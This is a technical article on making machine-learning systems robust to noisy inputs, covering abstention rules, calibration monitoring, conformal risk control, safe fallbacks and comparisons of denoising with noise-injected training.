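All of this depends on knowing σ. Suppose the sensor's noise has risen with age from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1, but the system still calculates with 0.5. It then abstains only when the reading is within 0.27 of zero. Its designers would expect a selective risk of 0.6 percent and an average cost of 0.12, but the actual figures are 11.7 percent and 1.15. Abstaining every time would give an average cost of 1.00, so the system does worse than it would with no sensor, even though it follows Chow's rule.

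Overestimating the noise is less harmful here. If the system assumes σ = 2 when the true value is 1, it abstains on almost every reading and its average loss is about 1.00. The average loss never exceeds that of always abstaining, because a system that overestimates the noise acts only when the true chance of error is below 10 percent.

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly estimated. But the estimates don't have to be accurate everywhere, because the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability lies, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a 10 percent threshold, mistaking a 1 percent chance of error for 4 percent doesn't change the decision, but mistaking 15 percent for 5 percent does.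 Developers should therefore check calibration most carefully around the threshold and on noisy inputs.

### Noticing that the noise has changed

A series of readings can reveal that the sensor has aged, even if nobody knows the correct answers, whereas a single reading of 0.5 cannot. One way to test for such a change is to bet against the assumption that nothing has changed. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors of this kind for models of how an environment responds to an agent.

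For the valve, the monitor could start with a stake of 1, multiplying it by 5 whenever a reading is more than 2 away from zero and by 0.9 otherwise. At σ = 0.5, these extreme readings occur 2.3 percent of the time, so the stake shrinks slightly on average. At σ = 1, they occur 16 percent of the time, and the stake tends to grow.

The monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100. If σ is still 0.5, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. If σ has risen to 1, the alarm comes after roughly 27 readings. The system can then estimate the new σ from the spread of recent readings, whose variance is 1 + σ², and update its abstention threshold.

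### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

An operator may have no formula for the chance of error, or may not trust the one provided. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the threshold directly from the errors on labelled cases that the model has not trained on:

1. Define a loss between 0 and B for each case. For a system that can abstain, the loss can be 1 if it acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise.
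2. Run the system on n labelled cases and calculate the average loss for every possible threshold.
3. Choose the least cautious threshold at which n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) is no higher than the limit.

The second term counts the next case as if it had the worst possible loss. With 500 cases, B = 1 and a 5 percent limit, the observed loss may be at most 4.81 percent, which allows 24 errors. With 50 cases, it may be at most 3.1 percent, which allows one error. With fewer than 19 cases, even zero errors would not meet the limit, so the system has to use its most cautious setting.

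If the conditions hold, the expected loss on the next case stays within the limit for any model, even if its confidence estimates are poor. Poor estimates only make the system abstain more often than necessary.

One condition is exchangeability, which means that the n labelled cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so it is no worse on average than the rest. The condition fails if the labelled cases come from clear days and the new one from fog.

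The loss must also never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. A loss that counts the cases where the model acts and is wrong meets this condition, but selective risk does not, because abstaining on a case that the model would have got right raises the error rate among the rest. A 5 percent limit on the first loss allows a selective risk above 5 percent, because that loss is averaged over all cases, including abstentions. For the valve sensor at σ = 1, the limit gives a threshold of about 0.64 with enough data. The model then acts on 69 percent of readings and gets 7.3 percent of those wrong.

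Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise as the threshold becomes more cautious, the method can fail completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one, which works well only if the original loss rarely rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers a more general condition, stability, which means that the chosen threshold depends little on any single case.

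### What an average limit leaves out

Suppose 90 percent of the valve readings have σ = 0.5 and 10 percent have σ = 1. If the sensor always answers, its overall error rate is 3.6 percent, which is within a 5 percent limit. The procedure would therefore result in no abstentions, even though the sensor is wrong on 15.9 percent of the noisier readings. To control errors on the noisiest inputs, an operator has to set a separate limit for them, which requires enough labelled noisy cases and a way to recognise such inputs in use.

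The guarantee also averages over the labelled cases that the operator happens to collect, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this with a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. They set a limit of 10 percent on the average share of each polyp that the model missed, and randomly split the data 1,000 times into 1,000 images for choosing the threshold and 781 for testing. The average share missed was 9.87 percent, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the limit.

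A stricter version requires the limit to hold for most of the sets of labelled cases an operator might collect. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for setting a threshold on a score. To keep 90 percent of new scores below the threshold, an operator could simply set it at roughly the 90th percentile of the observed scores. With 1,000 cases, raising it to about the 93.4th percentile ensures that the threshold meets this target for at least 90 percent of such sets.

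### Tests on corrupted images

Recent tests show how these methods behave when the noise increases after calibration. The tests use conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues show is a special case of their method. The classifier returns a set of classes, and the threshold is chosen so that the set contains the right class with a given frequency, such as 90 percent. If the set is empty, the classifier has in effect abstained.

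*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) calibrates on clean ImageNet photographs and tests on ImageNet-C. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Corruption and severity | Set contains the right class | Set is empty | Right class in non-empty sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 84% | 6% | 90% |
| Brightness, 5 | 75% | 10% | 83% |
| Contrast, 3 | 60% | 17% | 72% |
| Out-of-focus blur, 3 | 50% | 27% | 68% |
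| Contrast, 5 | 5% | 76% | 22% |

The classifier abstains more as the images get worse, which is useful, but still not nearly enough. At the most severe contrast loss, it returned a set for about a quarter of the images, and most of those sets were wrong. An operator who looked only at the abstention rate would wrongly conclude that the system was cautious enough.

Noise can also make the sets larger. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tests models that match images with text, with a method that adds the most probable classes first until their total probability passes a threshold. Noise spreads the probability over more classes, so more of them enter the set.

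Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the sets contained between 146 and 271 classes on average, but SigLIP's sets still included the right class only 53 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent. Averaged over Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and motion blur, CLIP's sets included the right class 90.5 percent of the time at the lowest severity and 86.6 percent at the highest, while SigLIP's rate fell from 88.5 to 70.0 percent. A list of 200 possible objects is too long to guide a decision, so a practical system should also treat long sets as abstentions.

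### Adjusting the threshold to new noise

If an engineer can state how much the noise may change, the threshold can include a margin for it. Suppose the threshold is a percentile of scores that measure how badly the right class fits each image. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives two corrections. If noise can raise a score by at most η, adding η to the threshold restores the guarantee. If noise can also change a share ρ of the scores by any amount, the percentile must rise by ρ. For a 90 percent target and ρ = 3 percent, the threshold is the 93rd percentile plus η, before small-sample corrections. If ρ reaches 10 percent, no finite threshold is high enough.

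*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested corrections of this kind by adding random noise to every pixel of the test images. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its target by more as the noise grew, while the corrected versions met it by using larger prediction sets. The corrections also require values for η and ρ, which are hard to supply for unmeasured noise such as fog.

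Weighted versions instead count some labelled cases more than others. If noise affects half the labelled cases but 80 percent of the inputs in use, each noisy case gets a weight of 1.6 and each clean one 0.4. This works only if the labelled cases include the kind of noise that occurs in use and the operator can estimate how common it has become. Unequal weights also reduce the effective amount of data, so 500 cases in this example are equivalent to about 370 equally weighted ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled inputs for a related correction, which helps where correct answers arrive late or never.

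Online versions change the threshold after every case. A typical rule is

new threshold = old threshold + step × (loss − limit)

With a step of 0.01 and a 5 percent limit, the threshold rises by 0.0095 after each error and falls by 0.0005 after each case without one. These changes cancel out when one case in 20 is an error. In the long run, the average loss approaches the limit even if the noise keeps changing, as long as the most cautious setting prevents all errors.

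This rule can take too long to adjust. If the valve sensor's threshold starts at zero and σ is 1, it takes roughly 400 readings to reach 0.3, where the rule still acts wrongly on 9.7 percent of readings. A larger step speeds up the adjustment but makes the threshold jump after every error. The rule also needs prompt feedback on whether each action was right, which is realistic for a forecast of the next hour's temperature but not for a diagnosis that a hospital confirms months later.

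### Choosing a cautious value instead of abstaining

In a moving vehicle, the fallback has to take effect within seconds. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) describe monitors that warn the driver to take over. However, they note that one uncertainty estimate for a steering network needed 128 runs per image. If each run took 10 milliseconds, a car at 80 km/h would travel 28 metres before the estimate was ready.

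As alternatives to relying on a person, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which adopts an international technical report, covers detectors that switch to another component and supervisors that keep a system's behaviour within safe limits. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Following the amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

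*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) works out what a supervisor could do for a lorry that follows another. The safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance. If the road under the leader has more grip than the follower assumes, the leader can stop in a shorter distance than expected, so the gap is too small.

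The traditional solution is to assume the highest possible friction, 1.1. At 80 km/h, the leader then needs 22.9 metres to stop. On dry asphalt with a friction of 0.8 it needs 31.5 metres, so a follower that knew this could safely drive 8.6 metres closer. A model can estimate the friction, but it may be wrong.

Suppose the model estimates friction at 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the system may underestimate friction in at most one case in 100,000. Groß and colleagues compare two designs. An uncertainty supervisor receives a single value that includes some margin, say 0.74, and the probability that the true friction is higher, here 0.6 percent. That probability is far above the limit, so the supervisor discards the estimate and uses the worst-case value of 1.1. A safety margin selector receives the whole distribution and picks the value that just meets the limit, about 0.81.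 The resulting gap is larger than the 0.64 estimate alone would give, but smaller than the worst-case gap.

Either design can also adapt its risk limit to the situation. In the simulation, the limit was one in 100,000 when a driver was watching and one in a million otherwise. The table gives the average gap for a follower that reacts within 0.1 seconds.

| Method | Average safe gap |
|---|---|
| Always assume the highest friction | 14.7 m |
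| Same uncertainty for all conditions | 13.7 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor, adaptive limit | 12.3 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m |
| Safety margin selector, adaptive limit | 10.4 m |

Passing on the whole distribution saved about 2 metres, much more than adapting the limit. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the best design reduced the gap by only 13 percent instead of 29, because the distance covered before braking is the same for every design. With a friction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, no design improved on the worst-case assumption.

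The simulation assumes that the stated uncertainty is exactly right, which would be very hard to establish for a limit of one in a million. With the binomial bound used for uncertainty wrappers, supporting the claim with 99.9 percent confidence would take about 6.9 million test cases without an error.

### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

A supervisor can always fall back on a friction of 1.1, but many fallbacks are safe only in some places. A delivery drone that loses its vision should land, unless it is above a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by changing how the robot moves before anything fails. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again.

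1. Before use, engineers define a recovery set, the states in which the robot can remain safe without its camera. For the drone, this could be standing on the ground away from the road.
2. At each step, the robot plans both its normal route and a fallback route into the recovery set. The fallback may rely only on sensors that keep working, such as those for speed and orientation.
3. Both plans must begin with the same action. The fallback plan must stay safe in the strongest expected wind and with the largest tolerated error in the camera's estimates.
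4. If a monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the robot follows the fallback plan from the step before.

A robot that makes its fallback plan while its camera is still reliable can carry out the plan without the camera. In a simulation, one drone slowed down as it approached a road and crossed only once it had found a plan that would take it all the way across. Another drone looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed, and it crash-landed on the road.

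Sinha and colleagues also simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position, but the weather could worsen during a run. When the alarm went off, the fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With a risk tolerance of 10 percent, the aircraft never left the runway. It would have failed without the fallback in over 80 percent of the runs in which it stopped.

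If the calibration runs contain m perception failures, the method guarantees that the chance of missing a new failure is at most the chosen tolerance plus 1/(m + 1), plus a term for any difference between calibration and use. Keeping this bound to 10 percent therefore requires at least ten recorded failures, and 0.1 percent requires at least 1,000. Nobody can tightly bound the last term without further assumptions, so snow that never occurred in calibration could invalidate the guarantee. The method also assumes that the remaining sensors are accurate, and it has no way to return to normal operation when the rain stops.

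### Spending a limited budget on interventions

Abstaining handles one doubtful input at a time. If the noise persists, adapting the model, retraining it or returning to an earlier version may use fewer resources than repeated abstention. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that makes this choice. It assigns each action a cost in arbitrary units, such as 0.05 for requesting one label, 0.2 for recalibrating, 0.3 for passing inputs to a person, 1 for adapting the model and 12 for retraining.

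The controller estimates what kind of change is under way from unlabelled inputs and chooses the action with the best balance of expected benefit and cost. It also requests correct labels for a random sample of recent inputs and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds a limit, the system stops acting on its predictions, passes inputs to a fallback and schedules stronger repairs.

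Such a bound needs a fair number of labels. With 100 labels, a simple bound at 95 percent confidence adds 12 percentage points to the observed error rate. To stay within the 20 percent limit that Lamaakal and colleagues used, the model could be wrong on at most seven of the 100. Their bound must be even wider because it has to hold at all times, not just once.

The controller was tested on tissue images from a sequence of hospitals and on CIFAR images with corruption and other changes. Each cell gives the total cost, then the number of safety violations.

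| Method | Hospital images | Altered CIFAR images |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm without any action | 3.2, 46 | 2.6, 52 |
| Abstention only | 9.8, 14 | 8.6, 19 |
| Controller without the error bound | 18.7, 7 | 16.8, 8 |
| Controller with the error bound | 24.6, 0 | 21.2, 0 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0, 3 | 52.0, 4 |

Abstention based on the model's own uncertainty cost little and prevented many violations, but far from all of them. This fits the valve example, where the confidence estimates became unreliable along with the predictions. Checking a few correct answers avoided that problem but cost about two and a half times as much.

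Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on the assumed prices. In the experiment, correct answers arrived after 50 steps, so a 20-step burst of noise would end before the bound could adjust. The method therefore suits lasting changes, such as a scratched lens or a new scanner, better than brief disturbances, such as a passing lorry. It also assumes a fixed price for human help, however many cases are awaiting review.

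### When people take over

Noise often affects many inputs at once, so it can overload reviewers when they are most needed. Suppose a system handles 60 cases an hour and abstains on 10 percent, sending these to a reviewer who can handle 12 an hour on average. If cases arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average of 10 minutes from referral to answer. If noise raises the abstention rate to 18 percent, the average rises to 50 minutes. At 25 percent, the backlog grows by three cases every hour.

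A designer can prevent this by capping referrals. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets its thresholds from limits on abstention rates, so the designer doesn't have to specify how serious each error is. But once the cap is reached, the system acts on doubtful predictions, so the remaining cases may need a different fallback, such as a safe stop.

Chow's rule should account for reviewers' mistakes. If a review has a loss of 1, an error has a loss of 10 and reviewers get 10 percent of the referred cases wrong, the expected loss from abstaining is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. The system should then abstain only when its own chance of error is above 20 percent. If overloaded reviewers get 30 percent wrong, the threshold rises to 40 percent. More referrals can then increase the total number of errors, which would violate conformal risk control's requirement that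 the loss not increase as the system abstains more.

An operator can measure the reviewers' error rate by mixing cases with known answers into the referrals. These cases need to be as noisy as the real referrals, because a reviewer who does well on clear photographs may do much worse on dark ones. The operator can also test whether reviewers do better without seeing the model's prediction, since a confident wrong answer could mislead them.

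A reviewer who sees only the noisy input faces the same Bayes error as the model. Reviewers can reduce that error by getting more information, for example by walking to the valve, asking the patient to repeat the sentence or, like the specialists in Thailand, consulting the patient's records. They need time and access to do this, and the penalty for abstaining should include both.

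## Comparing and combining the three interventions

A clinic that receives hurriedly typed referral letters could correct the spelling first, use a model trained on misspelled text, or have a person review letters for which the model's prediction is uncertain. Separate studies of each option don't show which is best, because they use different inputs and models. Some experiments compare two of the options directly, and which one works better depends on the task, the amount of training data and the design of the model.

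### Correcting typing errors or training on them

In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) compared a model trained on clean text, the same model with an automatic grammar corrector in front, and a model trained on a mixture of clean and corrupted text. They knew of no earlier comparison of this kind. From collections of corrected texts, such as essays by language learners, they estimated how often people make each kind of error. Their program then inserted errors at those rates, including missing accents, swapped letters and wrong word endings.

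Correcting the input first worked better for analysing the grammar of each word and for finding names, while training the model on errors worked better for translation from Czech to English. Náplava and colleagues had predicted this from the amount of training data. With little data, a model starts to memorise after only a few passes, too few to learn both the task and the errors. The translation model had plenty of data and capacity to learn both, and it had no corrector in front of it that could wrongly change correct words.

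They also tested translation on 2,223 Czech sentences that users had typed into an online translator, and on hand-corrected versions of them. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

| System | Sentences as typed | Sentences corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Grammar corrector in front | 44.1 | 50.4 |
| Trained on clean and corrupted text | 47.0 | 50.5 |

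The errors lowered the clean-trained model's score by 7.6 BLEU points. Training on errors recovered about half of that and the corrector about a tenth, but both lowered the score on corrected sentences by roughly half a point. If BLEU scores averaged like accuracy, which is only approximately true, training on errors would raise the overall score once about 10 percent of sentences were as noisy as these, while the corrector would do so only at about 38 percent.

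Correction worked better in a newer test with language models. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) damaged the instruction telling a model what to do with each text, such as classify it as positive or negative. In one method, the model first repaired the instruction, guided by a few examples. In another, called representation alignment, they trained the model so that a damaged instruction produced nearly the same internal numbers as the original. The table shows the share of its accuracy with undamaged instructions that the model lost, averaged over Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three tasks.

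| Method | Letters changed | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Majority vote over several rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| Representation alignment | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Repair by the same model | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Repeated repair by a model trained for it | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Simple repair removed most of the loss from changed letters but only a quarter of the loss from replaced words, which are correctly spelled and so harder to recognise as errors. The alignment training used only 2,900 pairs of damaged and original texts, so a lack of data could explain its weaker result on changed letters.

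This evidence is indirect for accidental noise. A program searched for the most harmful edits, so they resemble an attack more than hurried typing. An operator also usually writes the instruction once and can proofread it, while typing errors occur in the users' own text.

Correction may recover little of the lost performance in languages with few good correctors. A revised version of *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 0.64 at finding names in the original Hausa text, 0.19 in noisy text and 0.37 after automatic cleaning, which recovered about 40 percent of the loss. On factual questions, noise lowered the score from 72 to 68 and cleaning recovered nothing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that grammar correctors are not designed for Korean keystroke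 errors, which occur inside a syllable, and may change the meaning of a sentence.

### Filtering or noise injection for event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera reports an event when its brightness changes, so there are no frames. Random fluctuations in the circuit produce false events. *Learning from Noise* (Kowalczyk, Jeziorek and Kryjak, 2025) tested each of several training methods with several filters, which makes it especially useful for judging combinations.

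One study trained four kinds of network on three datasets. One version of the training data was filtered to remove noise already in the recordings. Another, for noise injection, contained false events at a rate that varied randomly between examples. At test time, the study added up to five false events per pixel per second, then either left the recording unfiltered or applied one of three filters. The simplest deletes any event with no other event near it in space and time.

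The table gives average accuracy over all noise levels on N-Cars, a set of real recordings with two classes. For each kind of training, "best filter" is whichever of the three filters gave the highest average.

| Network | Filtered training, no filter | Filtered training, best filter | Noise injection, no filter | Noise injection, best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 64.8% | 81.8% | 91.7% | 89.5% |
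| Vision transformer | 73.7% | 84.6% | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| Spiking | 62.4% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 87.6% |
| Graph | 64.8% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 76.8% |

For the first three networks, noise injection without a filter worked best, and adding a filter made the results slightly worse. The graph network did better with a filter under either kind of training. It connects each small group of events to at most 16 neighbours, and Kowalczyk and colleagues suggest that heavy noise leaves too few of these connections for useful information. Filtering out noise leaves more connections for real events.

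The advantage also varies in size. On N-Caltech101, which has 101 kinds of object, the vision transformer scored 69.6 percent with noise injection and 69.5 percent when trained on filtered data and used with a filter. On recordings without added noise, noise injection lowered scores by at most about one percentage point on average.

This table does not show the filters at their best settings. In the supplement to *Learning from Noise*, a sweep of settings with the convolutional network on N-Caltech101 found that two of the filters worked best with time windows about half as long as those in the main test. Noise injection still outperformed the filters at every setting, but the sweep covered only that network and dataset.

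The comparison is also somewhat unfair to filtering. The networks trained on filtered recordings had not trained on heavy noise, so they had not learned to handle the false events the filter missed. A fairer comparison would train them on recordings with added noise that had then been filtered.

Training on a range of noise levels mattered as much as training with noise at all. When every training example contained one false event per pixel per second, the convolutional network's accuracy on N-Cars averaged 78.9 percent and varied widely with the noise level. When the training noise varied, its accuracy averaged 91.7 percent and hardly changed with the noise level. In the supplement's test with real noise, recorded by a camera facing a motionless scene, the networks trained on varied artificial noise mostly kept their lead.

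Noise injection also has a speed advantage here. The two simpler filters processed between 1.4 and 1.9 million events per second on one processor core, and the neural filter processed only about 8,400 per second, even with a graphics processor. Modern event cameras can produce hundreds of millions of events per second. However, filtering events early reduces the data a device must transmit, store and process, so a battery-powered camera might still need a filter.

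### How a filter can undermine the other interventions

A filter can harm a model that already handles noise. In the linear case, putting the shrinking filter in front of the noise-trained model corrected for the same noise twice. The neural filter for event cameras had a much larger effect, lowering the noise-injected convolutional network's accuracy from 91.7 to 82.7 percent on N-Cars and from 45.6 to 22.3 percent on a harder set with 100 classes. Kowalczyk and colleagues think the filter removed too many real events. The filtered recordings probably also differed from the training data, as enhanced speech does for some recognisers, and these results are not enough to separate the two causes.

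A filter can also make a hopelessly noisy input look clean, so that the uncertainty estimate no longer reflects the noise. Suppose a filter replaces each valve sensor reading with the nearer state, −1 or +1, and passes it to a model trained on readings with σ = 0.5. If the noise rises to σ = 1, the filter still outputs −1 or +1, and the model gives every answer a confidence of 99.97 percent. It therefore never abstains. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for abstaining, the average penalty is 1.59. Without the filter it is 1.15, because the model, though still overconfident, abstains on readings close to zero.

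Generative speech enhancers make this possible. According to *AuraSE* (2026), they can produce fluent, high-quality audio with changed words. *PASE* (2025) points out that researchers mostly test them at high signal-to-noise ratios, where they tend to be reliable. It cites one enhancer that had a word error rate of 28.4 percent on a harder test set.

Yamauchi, Murata and Seki (2026) provide a partial measurement in *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement*. They ran about 100 hours of simulated noisy speech through an enhancer called Genhancer and tested which scores predicted the accuracy of the words in the output. They measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 if a score ranks the recordings exactly by accuracy and 0 if it has no relation to accuracy.

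DNSMOS, an automatic score for sound quality, better predicted whether a recording's words were right when it was calculated on the noisy recordings (correlation 0.55) than on the enhanced ones (0.32). A quality gate based on this score should therefore come before the enhancer.

The confidence of the recogniser, Whisper, changed in the opposite direction. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.50 on the noisy recordings and 0.77 on the enhanced ones. Part of this gain is expected, because accuracy was measured on the enhanced recordings. Still, at least one estimate reflected the errors after enhancement, so the valve example describes a risk rather than a general rule.

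Correlation also doesn't measure calibration. If every confidence score were 20 percentage points too high, the correlation would be the same, but a fixed abstention threshold would let through too many errors. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) found that a version of Whisper was well calibrated on clean speech but became increasingly overconfident as noise rose. An operator who adds an enhancer should therefore recalibrate the recogniser on enhanced recordings, including very noisy ones.

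### Retraining, keeping both versions and passing on uncertainty

The most direct remedy for unfamiliar inputs is to train the model on the filter's output, which had mixed results in the event-camera study. With the best filter for each kind of training, the convolutional network reached 81.8 percent accuracy on N-Cars when trained on filtered recordings and 79.9 percent when trained on the originals. With the simplest filter, training on filtered recordings improved accuracy on N-Cars but slightly reduced it on N-Caltech101.

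Retraining on denoised images can teach the model wrong labels if the filter invents detail. For example, if a denoiser turns a noisy cat into a dog and the training label is still "cat", the model learns to label a clear picture of a dog as a cat. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) addresses this by checking whether the classifier still gives each denoised image its original label. If not, the method treats the content as changed and separates that image from the others. The check repeats throughout training because a classifier trained only on clean images will at first misjudge some denoised ones. It could also set aside images that are merely difficult, which are often the most useful for training.

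A system can also give the model both the noisy and the filtered input, which preserves all the information and in principle lets the model learn when to ignore the filter. This requires a larger input and training on pairs of noisy and filtered inputs. When the model cannot change, an operator can run it on each version separately and treat disagreement between the outputs as a reason to abstain. This doubles the computation and misses cases where both versions lead to the same mistake.

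The filter can also output an estimate of its own uncertainty. Genhancer builds its output from a list of sound units and calculates a probability for each one it chooses. Yamauchi and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over each recording. The average correlated with word accuracy at 0.73, close to the 0.77 for Whisper's confidence. It predicted the other six quality measures, such as whether the voice still sounded like the same speaker, better than Whisper's confidence did.

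In one example, the enhancer had added meaningless sounds during a silence. The recording ranked in the top 39 percent on an automatic naturalness score but in the bottom fifth on the enhancer's own confidence. Using the enhancer's confidence requires no clean reference recording, but it does require access to the enhancer's probabilities, which a phone's built-in noise suppression is unlikely to provide.

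### Designs that join the filter and the model

A separate filter cleans the input without any information about which parts of it matter for the model's prediction. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (Nurko, Benita and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which restoration and classification influence each other. The method uses two diffusion models, which start from random numbers and remove noise in many small steps until they reach a plausible result. One restores the input, and the other estimates the scores the classifier would have given the clean input.

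1. Run the existing classifier on the noisy input to get first estimates of the class scores.
2. Take a step towards a clean input, using the noisy input and the current scores as guides.
3. Take a step towards clean scores, using the partly restored input as a guide.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both are free of noise, and use the final scores as the prediction.

This is the parallel version. The alternating version completes a restoration, updates the scores, and then repeats both steps. The nested version runs a restoration inside individual steps of the score estimate. All three leave the classifier unchanged. Training requires pairs of clean and noisy inputs but no labels, because the classifier's scores on the clean input serve as the target.

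The table shows accuracy when random noise replaced 30 percent of the pixels. The third column gives results for an ordinary diffusion restorer followed by the classifier, and the fourth gives results for URIE, a restorer trained partly to help classification.

| Images | No restoration | Restorer first | URIE first | Parallel | Nested | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.9% | 60.4% | 59.4% | 71.6% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
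| CIFAR-100 | 2.0% | 60.4% | 54.1% | 68.5% | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Small ImageNet images, 100 classes | 1.0% | 50.6% | 26.8% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 58.1% |

The gains are large, but the ordinary restorer looks weak on CIFAR-10. Accuracy with it was the same there as on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, and was about 60 percent for both noise and blur. A better restorer might narrow the gap. On larger ImageNet images with only ten classes, restoring first gave 86.5 percent accuracy and the parallel version gave 92.4 percent.

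For speech, the improvement was much smaller. On one set of noisy recordings, the base version of Whisper had a word error rate of 14.02 percent without enhancement, 10.04 percent after an ordinary diffusion enhancer and 9.75 percent with the nested version. The parallel, nested and alternating versions need about 2, 7 and 10 times as many network runs as a single diffusion model, although the runs that update the scores take less time than those that update the sound. The nested version makes sense for this task only if an operator values its 0.3-point advantage over the ordinary enhancer enough to accept the extra computation.

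Coupling may also make uncertainty harder to judge. Nurko and colleagues observe that the restored digits in their examples gradually become easier to classify. If the wrong digit scores highest at first, restoration could move the image towards a clear picture of that digit, making the mistake look correct. Their main results measure accuracy and word errors, so they do not show whether the final scores are well calibrated.

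In *Latent-Level Enhancement with Flow Matching for Robust Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yang and Chang (2026) put the filter inside the recogniser. The recogniser's encoder turns sound into lists of 256 numbers, and a final layer turns those lists into text. Between the encoder and the final layer, they added a network that shifts the lists for noisy speech towards those for clean speech. The network learned the direction of the shift from pairs of clean and noisy recordings, and it applies the shift in three steps. The recogniser's weights do not change.

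The tests covered signal-to-noise ratios from −5 to 10 dB. On noisy speech, the extra network reduced the average word error rate from 65.6 to 59.6 percent. Conv-TasNet, a conventional enhancer, reduced it to 38.8 percent, and using both reduced it to 36.1 percent. Adding the extra network to two other enhancers reduced the error rate by a further 1.6 to 2.3 points. Correcting the internal numbers therefore helps when combined with enhancement, but is much less effective than enhancement when used alone.

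This recogniser had not been trained on noisy speech, which explains why it gained so much from ordinary enhancement. The background noise in training and testing came from the same collection, so the gains may shrink in unfamiliar environments.

Neither study includes a model trained on noisy inputs in its main comparison. Nurko and colleagues argue that adapting a large model to one kind of noise often harms its performance on clean inputs and other kinds of noise, while Yang and Chang say that retraining is often impractical. Both studies' results are therefore most relevant to someone who cannot retrain the model but can read its class scores or internal numbers. For a developer who can retrain, the event-camera results are a reason to try noise injection first, since it adds no computation once the model is deployed.

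### Combining filtering and abstention in the valve sensor

The system could not abstain in these comparisons, so they don't show how much abstention helps once the inputs have been improved. The valve sensor example is simple enough that we can calculate this exactly. The table uses the same σ = 1, costs and abstention rule as before, and adds the option of averaging four readings with independent noise.

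| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, always answer | 100% | 15.9% | 1.59 |
| One reading, abstain when doubtful | 48% | 3.7% | 0.70 |
| Average of four readings, always answer | 100% | 2.3% | 0.23 |
| Average of four readings, abstain when doubtful | 93% | 0.6% | 0.12 |

Averaging reduces the cost more than abstention does because it adds new information. Abstaining on only 7 percent of cases then halves the remaining cost. For a system that already abstains, the three extra readings are worth taking if each costs less than about 0.19.

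The averaging has to preserve the information the abstention rule uses. If the sensor rounds each reading to −1 or +1 before a vote, the system can abstain only when the vote is tied or nearly tied. Its best option is to abstain on ties, which gives an average loss of 0.25. That is twice the loss of the proper combination and slightly more than the loss from averaging without abstention.

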